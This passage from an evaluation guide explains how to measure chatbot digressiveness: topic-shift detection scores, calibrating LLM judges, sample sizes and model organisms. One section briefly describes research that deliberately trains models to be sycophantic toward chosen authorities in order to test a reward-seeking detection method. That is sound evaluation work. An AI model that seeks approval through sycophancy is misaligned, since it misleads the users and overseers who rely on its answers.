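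### How accurately current methods find shifts

Programs find topic shifts very well in artificial dialogues but much less well in natural ones. DialSeg711, a popular test collection, consists of unrelated dialogues joined end to end, so the subject changes abruptly at each join. In TIAGE, the subjects drift as they do in ordinary chat. The table gives F1 scores on both collections for Def-DTS with three language models and for a small trained program from *CobSeg* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

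| Method | Natural chats (TIAGE) | Joined dialogues (DialSeg711) |
|---|---|---|
| Def-DTS with GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Def-DTS with Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Def-DTS with Qwen2.5 72B | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| CobSeg | 0.54 | 0.98 |

Small differences between scores from different papers mean little. RetroTS-T5, a classifier that Xie and colleagues trained on TIAGE, scored 0.68 on that dataset in their paper, 0.58 in *Def-DTS* and 0.07 in *CobSeg*. The gap between the table's two columns is more reliable because it appears for every method.

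The language models in the table are no longer current, and newer ones may do better. But there is a limit to how high a score on natural chat can meaningfully go, because people often disagree about where the subject changed. Xie and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It is calculated as (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and c is the share expected by chance. The annotators reached 0.479. When Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with the human ones, kappa was 0.485, so GPT-4o agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. For written text, Mackenzie, Shah and Frenett (2026) find in *Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models* that language models can outperform older methods but aren't yet reliable enough.

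These errors do more damage when shifts are rare. In TIAGE, people had marked 315 of the messages that Lee and colleagues scored as shifts, and Def-DTS found 210 of them, or 67%. It also flagged 76 of the other 1,149 messages, or 6.6%. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so the total of 286 flagged shifts was close to the correct 315. They wouldn't cancel for a model that seldom digresses. Suppose the same error rates applied to two chatbots that really change the subject in 2% and 12% of their turns. The program would report:

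- 0.02 × 0.67 + 0.98 × 0.066, or about 8%, for the first chatbot
- 0.12 × 0.67 + 0.88 × 0.066, or about 14%, for the second

A sixfold difference would shrink to less than twofold, and about five out of six flags for the first chatbot would be false alarms. The tester should therefore use the program only to find candidates and have a person read each flagged turn. A person should also read a random sample of the unflagged turns to estimate how many shifts the program missed.

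Def-DTS missed 105 topic shifts, 58 of which it had labelled as comments or answers. Some of these shifts may have followed a polite comment, which is another reason to split replies into smaller passages. It had labelled the other 47 as developing the topic, so the sample of unflagged turns should include plenty with that label.

Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, joined separate dialogues and asked ten language models whether each user message continued the subject or changed it. The models' F1 scores for detecting changes ranged from 0.21 for a small Mistral model to 0.98 for OpenAI's o3. Most models did worse the later the change came. A labeller given the entire conversation could therefore miss more digressions near the end, leading the tester to conclude wrongly that the model being tested had become more focused. Showing the labeller only a few neighbouring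 messages and the list of open requests should reduce this problem.

### Asides and real changes of subject

Users may take a long time to mention motorcycles by chance, so it is easier to have a simulated user mention them on cue. *SALMONN-duo* (2026), a paper on a voice assistant, used a similar method to create dialogues. The simulated user knew a starting topic that its partner couldn't see, and moved to a new topic when instructed.

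In that set-up, the user wants to change the subject, and a good assistant should follow. With an aside, the user mentions something else but still wants the letter. Testing both shows whether a model can tell a change of subject from an aside. The figures in the following table are illustrative.

| Model | Follows a real change of subject | Takes up an aside |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% |
| B | 95% | 40% |
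| C | 50% | 5% |

Models A and C have the same score for asides, but C apparently misses many of the user's cues, both important and unimportant, so "focused" is too favorable a description of it.

The wording of both kinds of message should stay the same for every model. When Sinha and colleagues added a phrase signaling the change of subject, Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score on casual chats rose from 0.55 to 0.77. A phrase such as "by the way" before an aside might likewise make the aside sound more like a request.

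The number of asides may also matter. In *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2025) analysed a simplified, one-layer version of the networks behind chatbots. Training gives the words of a topic an order of priority, and their network could leave the topic only if a lower-priority word appeared more often than all the higher-priority ones. If full-sized models behave similarly, they will be more likely to digress about motorcycles when a user mentions them in five messages than in one. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez also report that longer prompts did not noticeably increase spontaneous topic changes in modern models. They studied how models continue a text rather than how they treat users, so their findings are only a reason to check for these effects in conversation. If digressions become more common during a test, the tester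 should check whether asides have accumulated before attributing the change to the length of the conversation.

### Digressing or forgetting

A model might drop the letter because it tends to digress or because it has lost track of the letter. The digression rate is the same in both cases because the criteria don't include causes. The developer would need a different fix for each, though.

Branched probing can help show whether the model forgot the request. The tester copies the conversation just before the reply that digressed and asks the model in the copy, "Which of my requests have you not finished yet?" If the model names the letter, the information was still available to it when it started writing about motorcycles. If it can't, it more likely forgot the request. The tester should also ask this question in some conversations where every request is finished, because a model that always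 names the most recent task would otherwise seem to remember unfinished requests.

A correct answer doesn't show that the model was keeping the letter in mind, because the question is itself a reminder. *Beyond Continuity* suggests that a model can also answer correctly about the state of a conversation without handling the conversation accordingly. Sinha and colleagues asked ten models whether the user had changed the subject and which earlier messages were still relevant. After a complete change of subject, the list of relevant messages should have been empty. On casual chats, GPT-4o mini was the best at recognising changes that weren't announced by a phrase, with an F1 score of 0.81, yet it listed old messages as relevant at every change.

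A second check is to test whether a reminder keeps the model on topic. The tester makes several copies of the conversation at the same point and adds "I still need the letter" to the user's message in half of them. Suppose the model digresses in 50% of the unchanged copies. If it digresses in 45% of the copies with the reminder, it digresses even when the user has just repeated the request. If it digresses in only 5%, the original request had probably lost its influence on the reply. The unchanged copies are necessary because replies vary by chance, so some digressions would disappear on a second attempt even without a reminder.

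Sinha and colleagues found that models often make the opposite error and keep using old context after the user has moved on. This can look like good behaviour, but if the user has finished with the letter and is asking about her deposit, a model that goes back to the letter is not resuming an unfinished request. So "return" should apply only to requests that are still open.

### When a new subject helps the user

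Some changes of subject are what a user needs. In research on conversational search, *mixed initiative* means that the user and the system can each take the lead when appropriate. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (Gao, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the properties that make a search system conversational, and devotes a chapter to systems that ask clarifying questions, suggest what to ask next or recommend a new topic. A measure that counted every such move as a digression would rate models that never take the initiative as the least digressive.

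The test is whether the shift served the user's goal. A warning about carbon monoxide passes, even if it interrupts the letter. If the model stops to recommend contents insurance, that is a digression under the criteria sheet. The advice may be sensible, but it could have waited, and the letter is no worse without it.

The reader who judges a shift should see the conversation only up to the end of that shift, without the model's name, and decide whether the new subject helps with anything the user has asked for or protects the user from harm. Later turns are hidden because they can bias this judgement. The user in the worked conversation answered the question about motorcycles, probably out of politeness, and a reader who saw her answer might conclude that she welcomed the subject.

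The judgement is harder when the user's goal is vague. Gao and colleagues distinguish looking up a fact from *exploratory search*, where people read around a subject and change what they are looking for as they learn. Someone considering a move to Lisbon may be glad to hear about schools, taxes or the climate, and it's hard to say when such a request is finished. A tester can keep these conversations but should report them separately from those with a definite task.

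Useful shifts are also worth reporting alongside digressions. Suppose, for illustration, that two models each introduce a new subject in 12% of eligible turns. The first makes a useful shift in 10% of eligible turns and the second in only 2%. A program that counts topic changes would score the models the same, even though the first takes useful initiative and the second mostly digresses.

### Where the shifts lead

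A model might also keep drifting to the same subjects. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes a 2025 report from Anthropic that two copies of Claude Opus 4 tended to end up in a "spiritual bliss" state when they talked to each other. In more than 90% of conversations, the copies went from philosophical exploration to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplifies the other's tendencies, so a small leaning grows with every turn.

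Ko and Geiping's experiments show something similar for style rather than subject matter. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or a different model. Ko and Geiping then turned each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its debate topic, which removes much of the subject matter. When models debated their own copies, the replies started out similar and then moved towards a different region for each model. The same happened when the models had no side to defend.

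An LLM judge's scores suggest what these regions mean in practice. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, scoring 0.33 for this on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen 3.5 scored 0.12. Haiku's partners also began to make such comments more often. A model that stops to reflect on how the conversation is going has left the user's subject, so the tester should decide beforehand whether to count these comments as digressions.

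Conversations between models are weak evidence of how a model talks with people. A person who wants a letter keeps asking for it and is unlikely to repeat the model's musings in stronger form. Even between models, the partner made a large difference. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average about 24% closer together than when each debated its own copy. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partners' usual end points, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way. Lu and colleagues likewise found that a model's persona depends mostly on the user's latest message. Letting two copies of a model talk freely can suggest subjects to look for, but the tester then has to check whether those subjects come up in conversations with users.

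For that check, the tester records the topic each digression leads to, using only conversations without planted asides, since an aside about motorcycles would itself steer the model towards motorcycles. Suppose, for illustration, that 21 of one model's 60 digressions lead to history, compared with 6 of 60 for another model given the same requests. The first model then seems to have a leaning towards history as well as a tendency to digress.

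Broad categories make these destinations easier to label consistently. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), two people and a language model sorted 100 requests for advice by topic. With seven categories, agreement (kappa) was 0.72 between the two people and about 0.61 between the language model and each person. With 25 categories, the people's agreement was still 0.70, but the language model's agreement with them fell to between 0.55 and 0.57. However, broad categories can hide a narrow habit. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins would have been labeled something like "fiction" or "culture", so someone should also read the digressions.

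## Scoring the responses and deciding how many are needed

The next step is to apply the criteria sheet to every eligible turn. People can read the turns, an LLM judge can label them, or a program can count text features such as words or question marks. Contreras tried all three methods on the same models' answers, so his study is useful for comparing them.

### People, judges and text counts

He recruited 151 people online, who gave 906 ratings of 300 answers. Each person practised on two answers with feedback, then read exchanges between a user and a model and rated their agreement with five statements, one per trait. Three LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored all 2,500 answers on the same statements, with four worked examples in their instructions. No judge rated a model from its own developer, because judges tend to give higher scores to output like their own.

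Across the 25 models, the people's average ratings had a mean correlation of .51 with the judges' ratings. The table gives this correlation for each trait, followed by the average correlation between two judges rating the same answers and the reliability of the people's average ratings.

| Trait | People with judges | Judge with judge | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | .63 | .83 | .62 |
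| Responsiveness | .59 | .53 | .47 |
| Boldness | .55 | .48 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .53 | .66 | .31 |
| Deference | .25 | .32 | .31 |

Judges can apparently replace people for scoring guardedness, but not for scoring deference, where they hardly agree with one another. The question about deference was probably too vague, and if so, a better judge wouldn't help much. Deference includes staying within the scope of the request, so asking a judge how "digressive" an answer is, without further explanation, may lead to the same problem.

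Noise limits these correlations, as it did for the questionnaire. The maximum correlation between two noisy sets of scores is √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities. The human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of .31, so even a flawless judge could have reached only √.31, or about .56. The actual correlation of .53 is close to that maximum. The maximum for deference is the same, and the actual correlation of .25 is well below it. A tester who sees a low correlation should therefore check the reliability of the human ratings before concluding that the judge is inaccurate.

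More ratings raise the limit. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising verbosity's reliability from .31 to .62 would take about 3.6 times as many, or roughly 130 ratings per model instead of 37. This need not be expensive. Contreras paid $2.50 for a session that produced six usable ratings, about 42 cents each. Rating a turn from the middle of a long conversation would cost more because it would take longer to read.

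A text count gives the same result each time, so its only problem is validity. It works when the trait is the use of a particular word, as with ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. It can fail badly when the words only indicate the trait. Contreras counted phrases that usually signal a refusal, expecting guarded models to use more of them, but the models that people rated as more guarded tended to use fewer (r = −.42). His prompts invited caution rather than outright refusal, and the count had apparently picked up polite deflections, so he left it out of his conclusions.

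A keyword search can't identify digressions, but word counts are still worth reporting alongside the digression rate, because a model that writes 600 words per turn has more room to digress than one that writes 150. If two models have different digression rates but similar numbers of digressions per thousand words, the difference in rates may be mostly due to response length.

A tester can also use a judge for only part of the scoring. Zhang and colleagues used an LLM judge only to assess whole responses, and checked their system's record of the user's preferences against reference labels. For digressiveness, a program can similarly count the words and turns, so that a reader or judge only has to decide whether a passage is a digression.

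### Errors that judges share

The judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at .87, compared with .44 for people. Contreras concludes that the judges' ratings depend almost entirely on length, while people give length only moderate weight. But part of the gap comes from noise in the human ratings. Dividing .44 by √.31 to correct for this noise gives about .79, so with enough raters, the human ratings might have followed word count almost as closely as the judges' did.

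The result for responsiveness is harder to explain by noise. The models' self-reports correlated at .53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's ratings. Correcting for unreliability raises the second figure to only .26. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't weaken the link between the self-reports and the judges' ratings. Contreras suggests that training may have given the judges and the tested models a similar idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. The evidence is thin, because it rests on 25 models and a single test with p = .042, which would not survive a correction for testing five traits. Still, a tester who checked the responsiveness questionnaire only against LLM judges would have concluded that it worked.

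Agreement among judges can't reveal a bias they all share. Suppose three judges all mistake safety warnings for digressions. They will agree on every warning, so their agreement will be higher than if only one of them made the mistake. Averaging their labels won't remove the error either, because averaging only removes errors that differ between judges. To find a shared error, the tester needs labels from outside the group, normally from people, and these will reveal only the biases that people don't share.

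Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. They set up ten judges by giving five open models two styles of prompt each, and had them pick the better of two answers where the right choice was known. The average correlation between two judges' errors was .21. The number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information is

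n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For these ten, it comes to 10 / (1 + 9 × .206), or about 3.5.

More accurate judges did not make more independent errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at .56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They come from different companies, so choosing judges from several developers does not guarantee independence. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, although the three leading models alone had a slightly more accurate majority vote (93.3% against 91.5%). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been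 independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on less than one item in the whole set.

These experiments used questions with known right answers, and judges may share more or fewer errors when they label traits. But a unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would be.

### Blinding and the form of the question

*Blinding* means hiding from the scorer anything that could create an expectation. When comparing two models, the tester removes the models' names, including any in the replies, and shuffles the turns so that the scorer doesn't read all of one model's turns together. The scorer also shouldn't know which model the tester expects to digress more. If the test is meant to show whether digressions increase over a conversation, the tester should also remove the turn numbers, but the scorer still needs the list of open requests to apply the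 criteria.

Blinding is never complete, because a regular user may recognise a model by its style and a judge model may favour text that resembles its own. The tester can ask human raters at the end to guess which model wrote each reply. If they guess well, the scores may partly reflect the models' reputations.

The scorer can answer a broad question on a scale ("How digressive is this reply, from 1 to 5?") or several narrow questions with yes or no:

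- Was a request from the user unfinished when the reply began?
- Does the reply contain at least one full sentence about something other than that request?
- Could a reader delete the passage without making the answer less complete, accurate or safe?
- Did the passage come before the model had finished the request?

A turn counts as a digression if all four answers are yes. When two raters disagree, the tester can see which question they answered differently and rewrite it. With the broad scale, one rater's 3 may be another's 4, and a score of 2.6 can't be converted into a rate. Contreras used broad statements, and people's agreement about individual answers ranged from .18 to .43, where 1 is perfect. His scores for the models were usable only because each averaged dozens of ratings.

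Scales suit traits such as warmth, which show in a reply as a whole rather than in any one sentence. A side-by-side comparison may be even more sensitive to these traits. The rater reads two models' replies to the same message and says which is warmer, or that they can't tell. The tester has to randomise which reply comes first, since raters, especially LLM judges, may prefer a reply because of its position. Like a trait ranking, a side-by-side result doesn't show how often the trait appears.

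### Calibrating a judge on labelled turns

Before relying on a judge, the tester compares its labels with those of people who applied the same scoring sheet separately and then settled their disagreements. The tester uses some of the labelled turns to improve the judge's instructions and holds back the rest for the final check, because the judge will look more accurate than it is on turns used to adjust its instructions.

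Raw agreement between two scorers is misleading when a trait is rare. Suppose two scorers label 400 turns and each flags 20 as digressions, but only eight of those turns are flagged by both. They disagree on 24 turns, so they agree on 94%. But two scorers who each flagged 5% of the turns at random would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is only (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37.

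Kappa also changes with how common the trait is. For example, a judge that flags 80% of real digressions and wrongly flags 5% of other turns has a kappa of .75 against the true labels if half of the turns contain a digression, but .51 if 4% do. Calibrating on an evenly balanced set therefore gives a higher kappa than the same judge would get where digressions are rare. Testers would do better to report the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real digressions that it flags (here 80%), and its *specificity*, the share of other turns that it leaves unflagged (here 95%). These stay the same when the trait becomes rarer, as long as the judge's behaviour depends only on whether a turn contains a digression.

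If θ is the true rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, the judge will flag this share of turns:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

For a model that digresses in 4% of eligible turns, the flagged share is 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 8%. For a model that digresses in 7%, it is 10.25%. (All the figures for digressiveness in this section are illustrative.) Only 3.2 of the first model's 8 percentage points come from actual digressions, so 60% of its flagged turns are false alarms. The scoring errors also shrink the difference between the models from 3 percentage points to 2.25.

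Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, undo this distortion with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Correcting for the judge's errors turns the 8% into (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 4%, and the 10.25% into 7%. The result depends heavily on the specificity. If the judge's real specificity is 93% rather than 95%, the same 8% corresponds to a true rate of only 1.4%.

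The tester knows the sensitivity and specificity only from a limited number of labelled turns, so the confidence interval has to include that uncertainty. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of turns the judge scored, m₁ the number of labelled turns with a digression, and m₀ the number without one. Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide the labels between the two kinds of turn. For this judge and a flagged rate of 8%, the best ratio is nearly six turns without a digression to one with it, or about 340 and 60 out of 400. With 2,570 scored turns, the 95% interval is then 4% plus or minus about 3.3 points, and about four fifths of the variance comes from the uncertain specificity.

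If people read 400 random turns from different conversations and counted the digressions, the margin would be about 1.9 points. The labels are more useful for estimating the rate directly than for correcting the judge. By Lee and colleagues' criterion, calibrating this judge is the better use of randomly chosen labels only when the true rate is above about 12.5%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous models' answers, and none was accurate enough for calibration to beat human scoring alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

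Collecting the labels also takes a lot of work when the trait is rare. If 4% of turns contain a digression, someone has to read about 1,500 random turns to find 60. Taking the 60 from turns the judge has already flagged would be quicker, but the judge would then appear to have a sensitivity of 100%.

Comparing two models adds another risk, because the judge may make more mistakes on one of them. Suppose two models both digress in 4% of turns, but the second writes in a rambling style that lowers the judge's specificity to 92%. The judge flags 8% of the first model's turns and 10.9% of the second's. If both rates are corrected with the first model's calibration, they become 4% and 7.8%, so the second model appears to digress almost twice as often as the first when their true rates are equal.

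In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that a judge can be better at grading one model's exam answers than another's. He measured a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. Using the same calibration for both models gave a confident but wrong result about which was more accurate in biology. The labelled turns should therefore include enough from each model to check the judge on each separately.

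### How many turns and conversations

The tester has to decide in advance which difference the test should be able to detect, here 4% against 7% of eligible turns. The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% *power*. If the models are really the same, the test will declare a difference 5% of the time, and if they differ as expected, it will find the difference 80% of the time. The number of independent turns needed from each model is

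n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. With 0.04, 0.07 and 0.055, n is about 905.

Turns from the same conversation are not independent, though. They share a user and a subject, and one digression may lead to another. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures how much more alike turns from the same conversation are than turns from different conversations. With m eligible turns per conversation, the tester has to multiply the number of turns by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC. For ten turns and an ICC of .05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × .05 = 1.45, so the 905 turns become about 1,313, or 132 conversations with each model.

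The ICC should come from a pilot, because the number of conversations needed depends on it. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which deals with students taught in groups, most values lie between 0 and .20. At .20, the tester would need 254 conversations. If the conversations are longer, the tester needs fewer of them but has more to read. With 30 eligible turns each and an ICC of .05, 74 conversations would be enough, but they would contain about 2,220 turns.

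*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as discarding about 90% of the data.

The same problem arises if the 132 conversations come from only eight scenarios. Conversations about the same scenario will resemble one another, so the number of scenarios limits what the tester can conclude. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for the standard corrections. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. Judges' votes on one answer form a group too. Hossain and colleagues took samples of 100 answer pairs and treated ten judges' votes on each pair as independent,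 giving 1,000 observations per sample. On one topic, 28% of the samples showed a significant difference that disappeared when each pair counted once.

With the imperfect judge, the tester compares 8% with 10.25%, and the same formula gives about 2,570 turns. Multiplying by 1.45 brings the total to 373 conversations. This may be somewhat too high, because independent errors by the judge would make scores from the same conversation less alike. If all its errors were independent, about 300 conversations would be enough. But a judge that misreads one reply may well misread the next for the same reason, so 373 is safer.

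A third option is the method suggested for topic shifts, in which human readers check every turn that the judge flags. The tester then compares the rates of digressions that the judge caught, which are 80% of the true rates. The table assumes that the readers make no errors.

| Method | Rates compared | Independent turns per model | Conversations per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read every turn | 4% and 7% | 905 | 132 |
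| The judge works alone | 8% and 10.25% | 2,570 | 373 |
| The judge flags, people check | 3.2% and 5.6% | 1,145 | 167 |

The combined method needs slightly more conversations than the first, but people read only about 300 flagged turns instead of 2,640. They should also read a random sample of unflagged turns from each model, mixed in with the others so that they don't know which the judge flagged. This lets the tester check whether the judge misses a larger share of one model's digressions, which would distort the comparison. If the judge caught 80% of the first model's digressions but only 60% of the second's, true rates of 4% and 7% would be measured as 3.2% and 4.2%.

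Giving both models the same openings and the same simulated user can reduce the number of conversations needed. Some scenarios make every model more likely to digress, and subtracting one model's rate from the other's within each scenario removes that shared variation. According to Miller, this improves precision by changing only the analysis. The gain is modest for a rare trait because ten turns give only a rough estimate of how digressive a conversation tends to be, which limits how strongly the two models' rates can correlate across scenarios. With an ICC of .05, the correlation can be at most about .34, so pairing could reduce the 132 conversations to about 86 at best.

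Repeating the same scenario helps less than adding a new one. In one of Miller's examples, answering each question twice reduces the variance by a third and answering it four times reduces it by half, but no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. He advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, since this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. A tester who wants to know what users experience should use the temperature users get.

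### Testing several traits at once

A tester who has collected 132 conversations may want to score them for other traits too, which raises the chance of finding a false difference. If the tester compares two identical models on 20 traits at the 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers two corrections. *Holm's procedure* keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. With five traits, it compares the smallest p-value with .05/5, the next with .05/4, and so on, accepting each trait until a p-value is too large. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* allows some false findings but keeps their expected share among all findings below 5%. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × .05/5, then accepts the trait with the largest p-value that passes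 and every trait with a smaller one.

Suppose five tests give p-values of .004, .012, .020, .030 and .600. Holm's procedure counts only the first two as significant, because .020 is larger than .05/3. Benjamini–Hochberg counts the first four. Holm's is the better choice when a single false claim would do damage, such as a public statement that a rival's model is sycophantic. Benjamini–Hochberg is better suited to finding traits to examine further in new conversations.

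The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every trait the tester examined, including those left out of the write-up, which is why *evalci* applies it to all the comparisons. Variants of one trait also count, such as digressions on plain requests, on tempting requests and in late turns.

Stricter tests need more data. Distinguishing 4% from 7% at a significance level of .01, the strictest of Holm's thresholds for five traits, raises the number of conversations needed from 132 to about 196. Evaluators can avoid this increase by naming digressiveness as the main trait before collecting data, testing it at the full .05 level, and treating the other four as exploratory.

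### Differences too small for users to notice

Automated conversations cost so little that a tester can run enough of them to make almost any difference statistically significant. Suppose one model digresses in 4% of eligible turns and another in 4.5%. With about 3,700 conversations per model, ten eligible turns per conversation, and accurate labels, a test would usually detect the difference. But the second model would produce only one extra digression every 20 conversations, which hardly anyone would notice.

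Users could easily miss even a difference between 4% and 7%. The average conversation contains 0.4 digressions with one model and 0.7 with the other. A user who had one conversation with each model and picked the one that digressed more, tossing a coin if they were equal, would correctly identify the more digressive model about 60% of the time. Someone who uses the model all day would have a better chance of noticing, as would the company that answers complaints from millions of users.

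A p-value doesn't show whether a difference is large enough to matter, so the tester has to set a minimum difference beforehand, preferably using evidence from users. One way to get this evidence is to show people blinded sets of conversations with different numbers of digressions and find out when they begin to prefer the set with fewer. The minimum depends on how harmful the behavior is as well as how often it occurs. An increase of half a percentage point is trivial for digressions but would be a reason to stop a release if the behavior were encouraging suicidal thoughts.

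The result should then include the confidence interval for the difference. If the 132 conversations with each model show exactly 4% and 7%, the interval runs from about 0.9 to 5.1 points. If the tester had set the minimum at 2 points, the test would have shown that the second model digresses more often, but not that the difference is large enough to matter. To show that, the whole interval would have to lie above 2 points, which would take more than four times as many conversations.

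## Testing the measure on models with a known trait

If a test finds no difference in digressiveness between two models, they may be alike, or they may differ by an amount the test can't detect. A power calculation can't show which is true, because it assumes that the prompts, the judge and the readers all work as planned. To find out whether the test can detect such a difference, the tester has to run the whole test on models known to differ.

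*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies this reasoning to a method for finding out whose approval a model is trying to win. Nobody knows the right answer for a new model, so the method's result can't be checked. The researchers therefore trained models to each be sycophantic towards a particular authority and checked whether the method identified it. If it had identified the same authority for every model, the method would probably have been at fault. A model trained to show a chosen behaviour for this kind of purpose is called a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

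### Finding the weakest trait the test detects

For digressiveness, the procedure has six steps:

1. Make versions of one model that digress at different rates. If the original digresses in 4% of eligible turns, the others might digress in 5%, 6%, 7% and 10%.
2. Have people read a random sample of turns from each version to establish its real rate. With 1,500 turns, the margin on a rate of 4% is about one percentage point.
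3. Make versions with look-alike traits, such as verbosity or caution, and a control version that goes through the same training without a target trait.
4. Have a colleague replace the versions' names with codes.
5. Run the full test and write down the results before the colleague reveals the codes.
6. Find the lowest rate that the test distinguishes from the control at least 80% of the time. This is the *detection threshold*.

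The last step requires many comparisons, because one success could be luck. A tester can collect 1,000 conversations with each version, draw 167 at random from each of two versions, compare them, and repeat the draw a thousand times. (A judge whose flags people check needs 167 conversations per model to tell 4% from 7%.) If the test works as planned, the results should look like this illustration:

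| Real rate | Comparisons with the 4% version that find a difference |
|---|---|
| 5% | 18% |
| 6% | 50% |
| 7% | 80% |
| 10% | Over 99% |

The detection threshold here is 7%, so when this test finds no difference between a model that digresses in 4% of turns and another model, the second could easily digress in 5% or 6%. If the test detects the 7% version only half the time, some part of it works worse than the tester assumed. For example, the judge may miss more digressions than it did during calibration, or conversations may vary more than they did in the pilot.

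*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes an inexpensive way to check whether an implanted habit appears at all. For each habit, a language model wrote 200 realistic user messages that gave the habit a natural chance to appear without mentioning it, and the replies were scored on six yes/no questions. Evaluating 25 models took about an hour and a half and cost $92.50. Two hundred messages are enough for a strong habit, but for one that appears in 4% of replies, they leave a margin of error of almost three percentage points.

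### Giving a model the trait by instruction

The easiest way to make a digressive version of a model is to add "You tend to wander off the subject" to the system prompt, but the model will probably overdo it. It also can't keep to a rate such as one turn in twenty, because it has no access to its other conversations. A program can control the rate by choosing turns at random and giving the model a hidden instruction to digress in those turns. If the original model digresses in 4% of turns and always follows the instruction, adding it to about 3% of turns raises the rate to about 7%.

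Instructed traits also appear in contexts where they don't belong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models habits tied to a context, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. Models trained to have a habit showed it in at most 1% of unrelated replies, compared with up to 12.5% for models instructed to have it, even after the researchers revised the instructions.

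Instructions can also lose their effect during a conversation. *Persona Cartography* (2026), a study of personality adapters, tracked openness to experience in Llama 3.1 8B over 15 turns, with 20 conversations per setting. A system prompt lowered the model's openness at first, but it drifted back towards its usual level. An adapter kept it low throughout. Because their effect fades, instructions are a poor way to test whether a measure gives steady results. They are still a good way to test whether it detects drift, since the tester knows roughly how the trait should change.

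### Training an adapter and scaling it

An adapter adds changes, ΔW, to a model's weights, W. The tester can scale these changes by a factor s, so that the model runs with the weights W + sΔW. At s = 0 it is the original model, at s = 1 it has the full training, and at a negative s the changes are reversed. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim do something similar with whole models by subtracting the original model's weights from those of a version trained on a trait.

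*Persona Cartography* trained ten adapters, one to strengthen and one to weaken each Big Five trait, using a modified form of Open Character Training. Across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each adapter moved its trait more or less steadily in one direction as the factor rose. Reversing the adapter that strengthened neuroticism had much the same effect as applying the one that weakened it. When adapters were combined, their effects roughly added up. With both the low-conscientiousness and high-extraversion adapters, Llama scored about the same on each trait as it did with that trait's adapter alone. A tester could combine adapters in this way to make a model that is both digressive and verbose, then check whether the measure still separates the two traits.

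Most of the evidence on behaviour comes from Llama 3.1 8B, for which an LLM judge scored free-form answers. The researchers tested the other models mainly with multiple-choice questions. Scaling the adapters by very large factors also damaged the models. In one version of the experiment, which used a model trained only on text from before 1930, a user asked how to resist returning to a distracting habit. Without an adapter, the model gave a fairly long answer recommending hunting, fishing and study. With the low-conscientiousness adapter at double strength, its whole answer was "by not going back."

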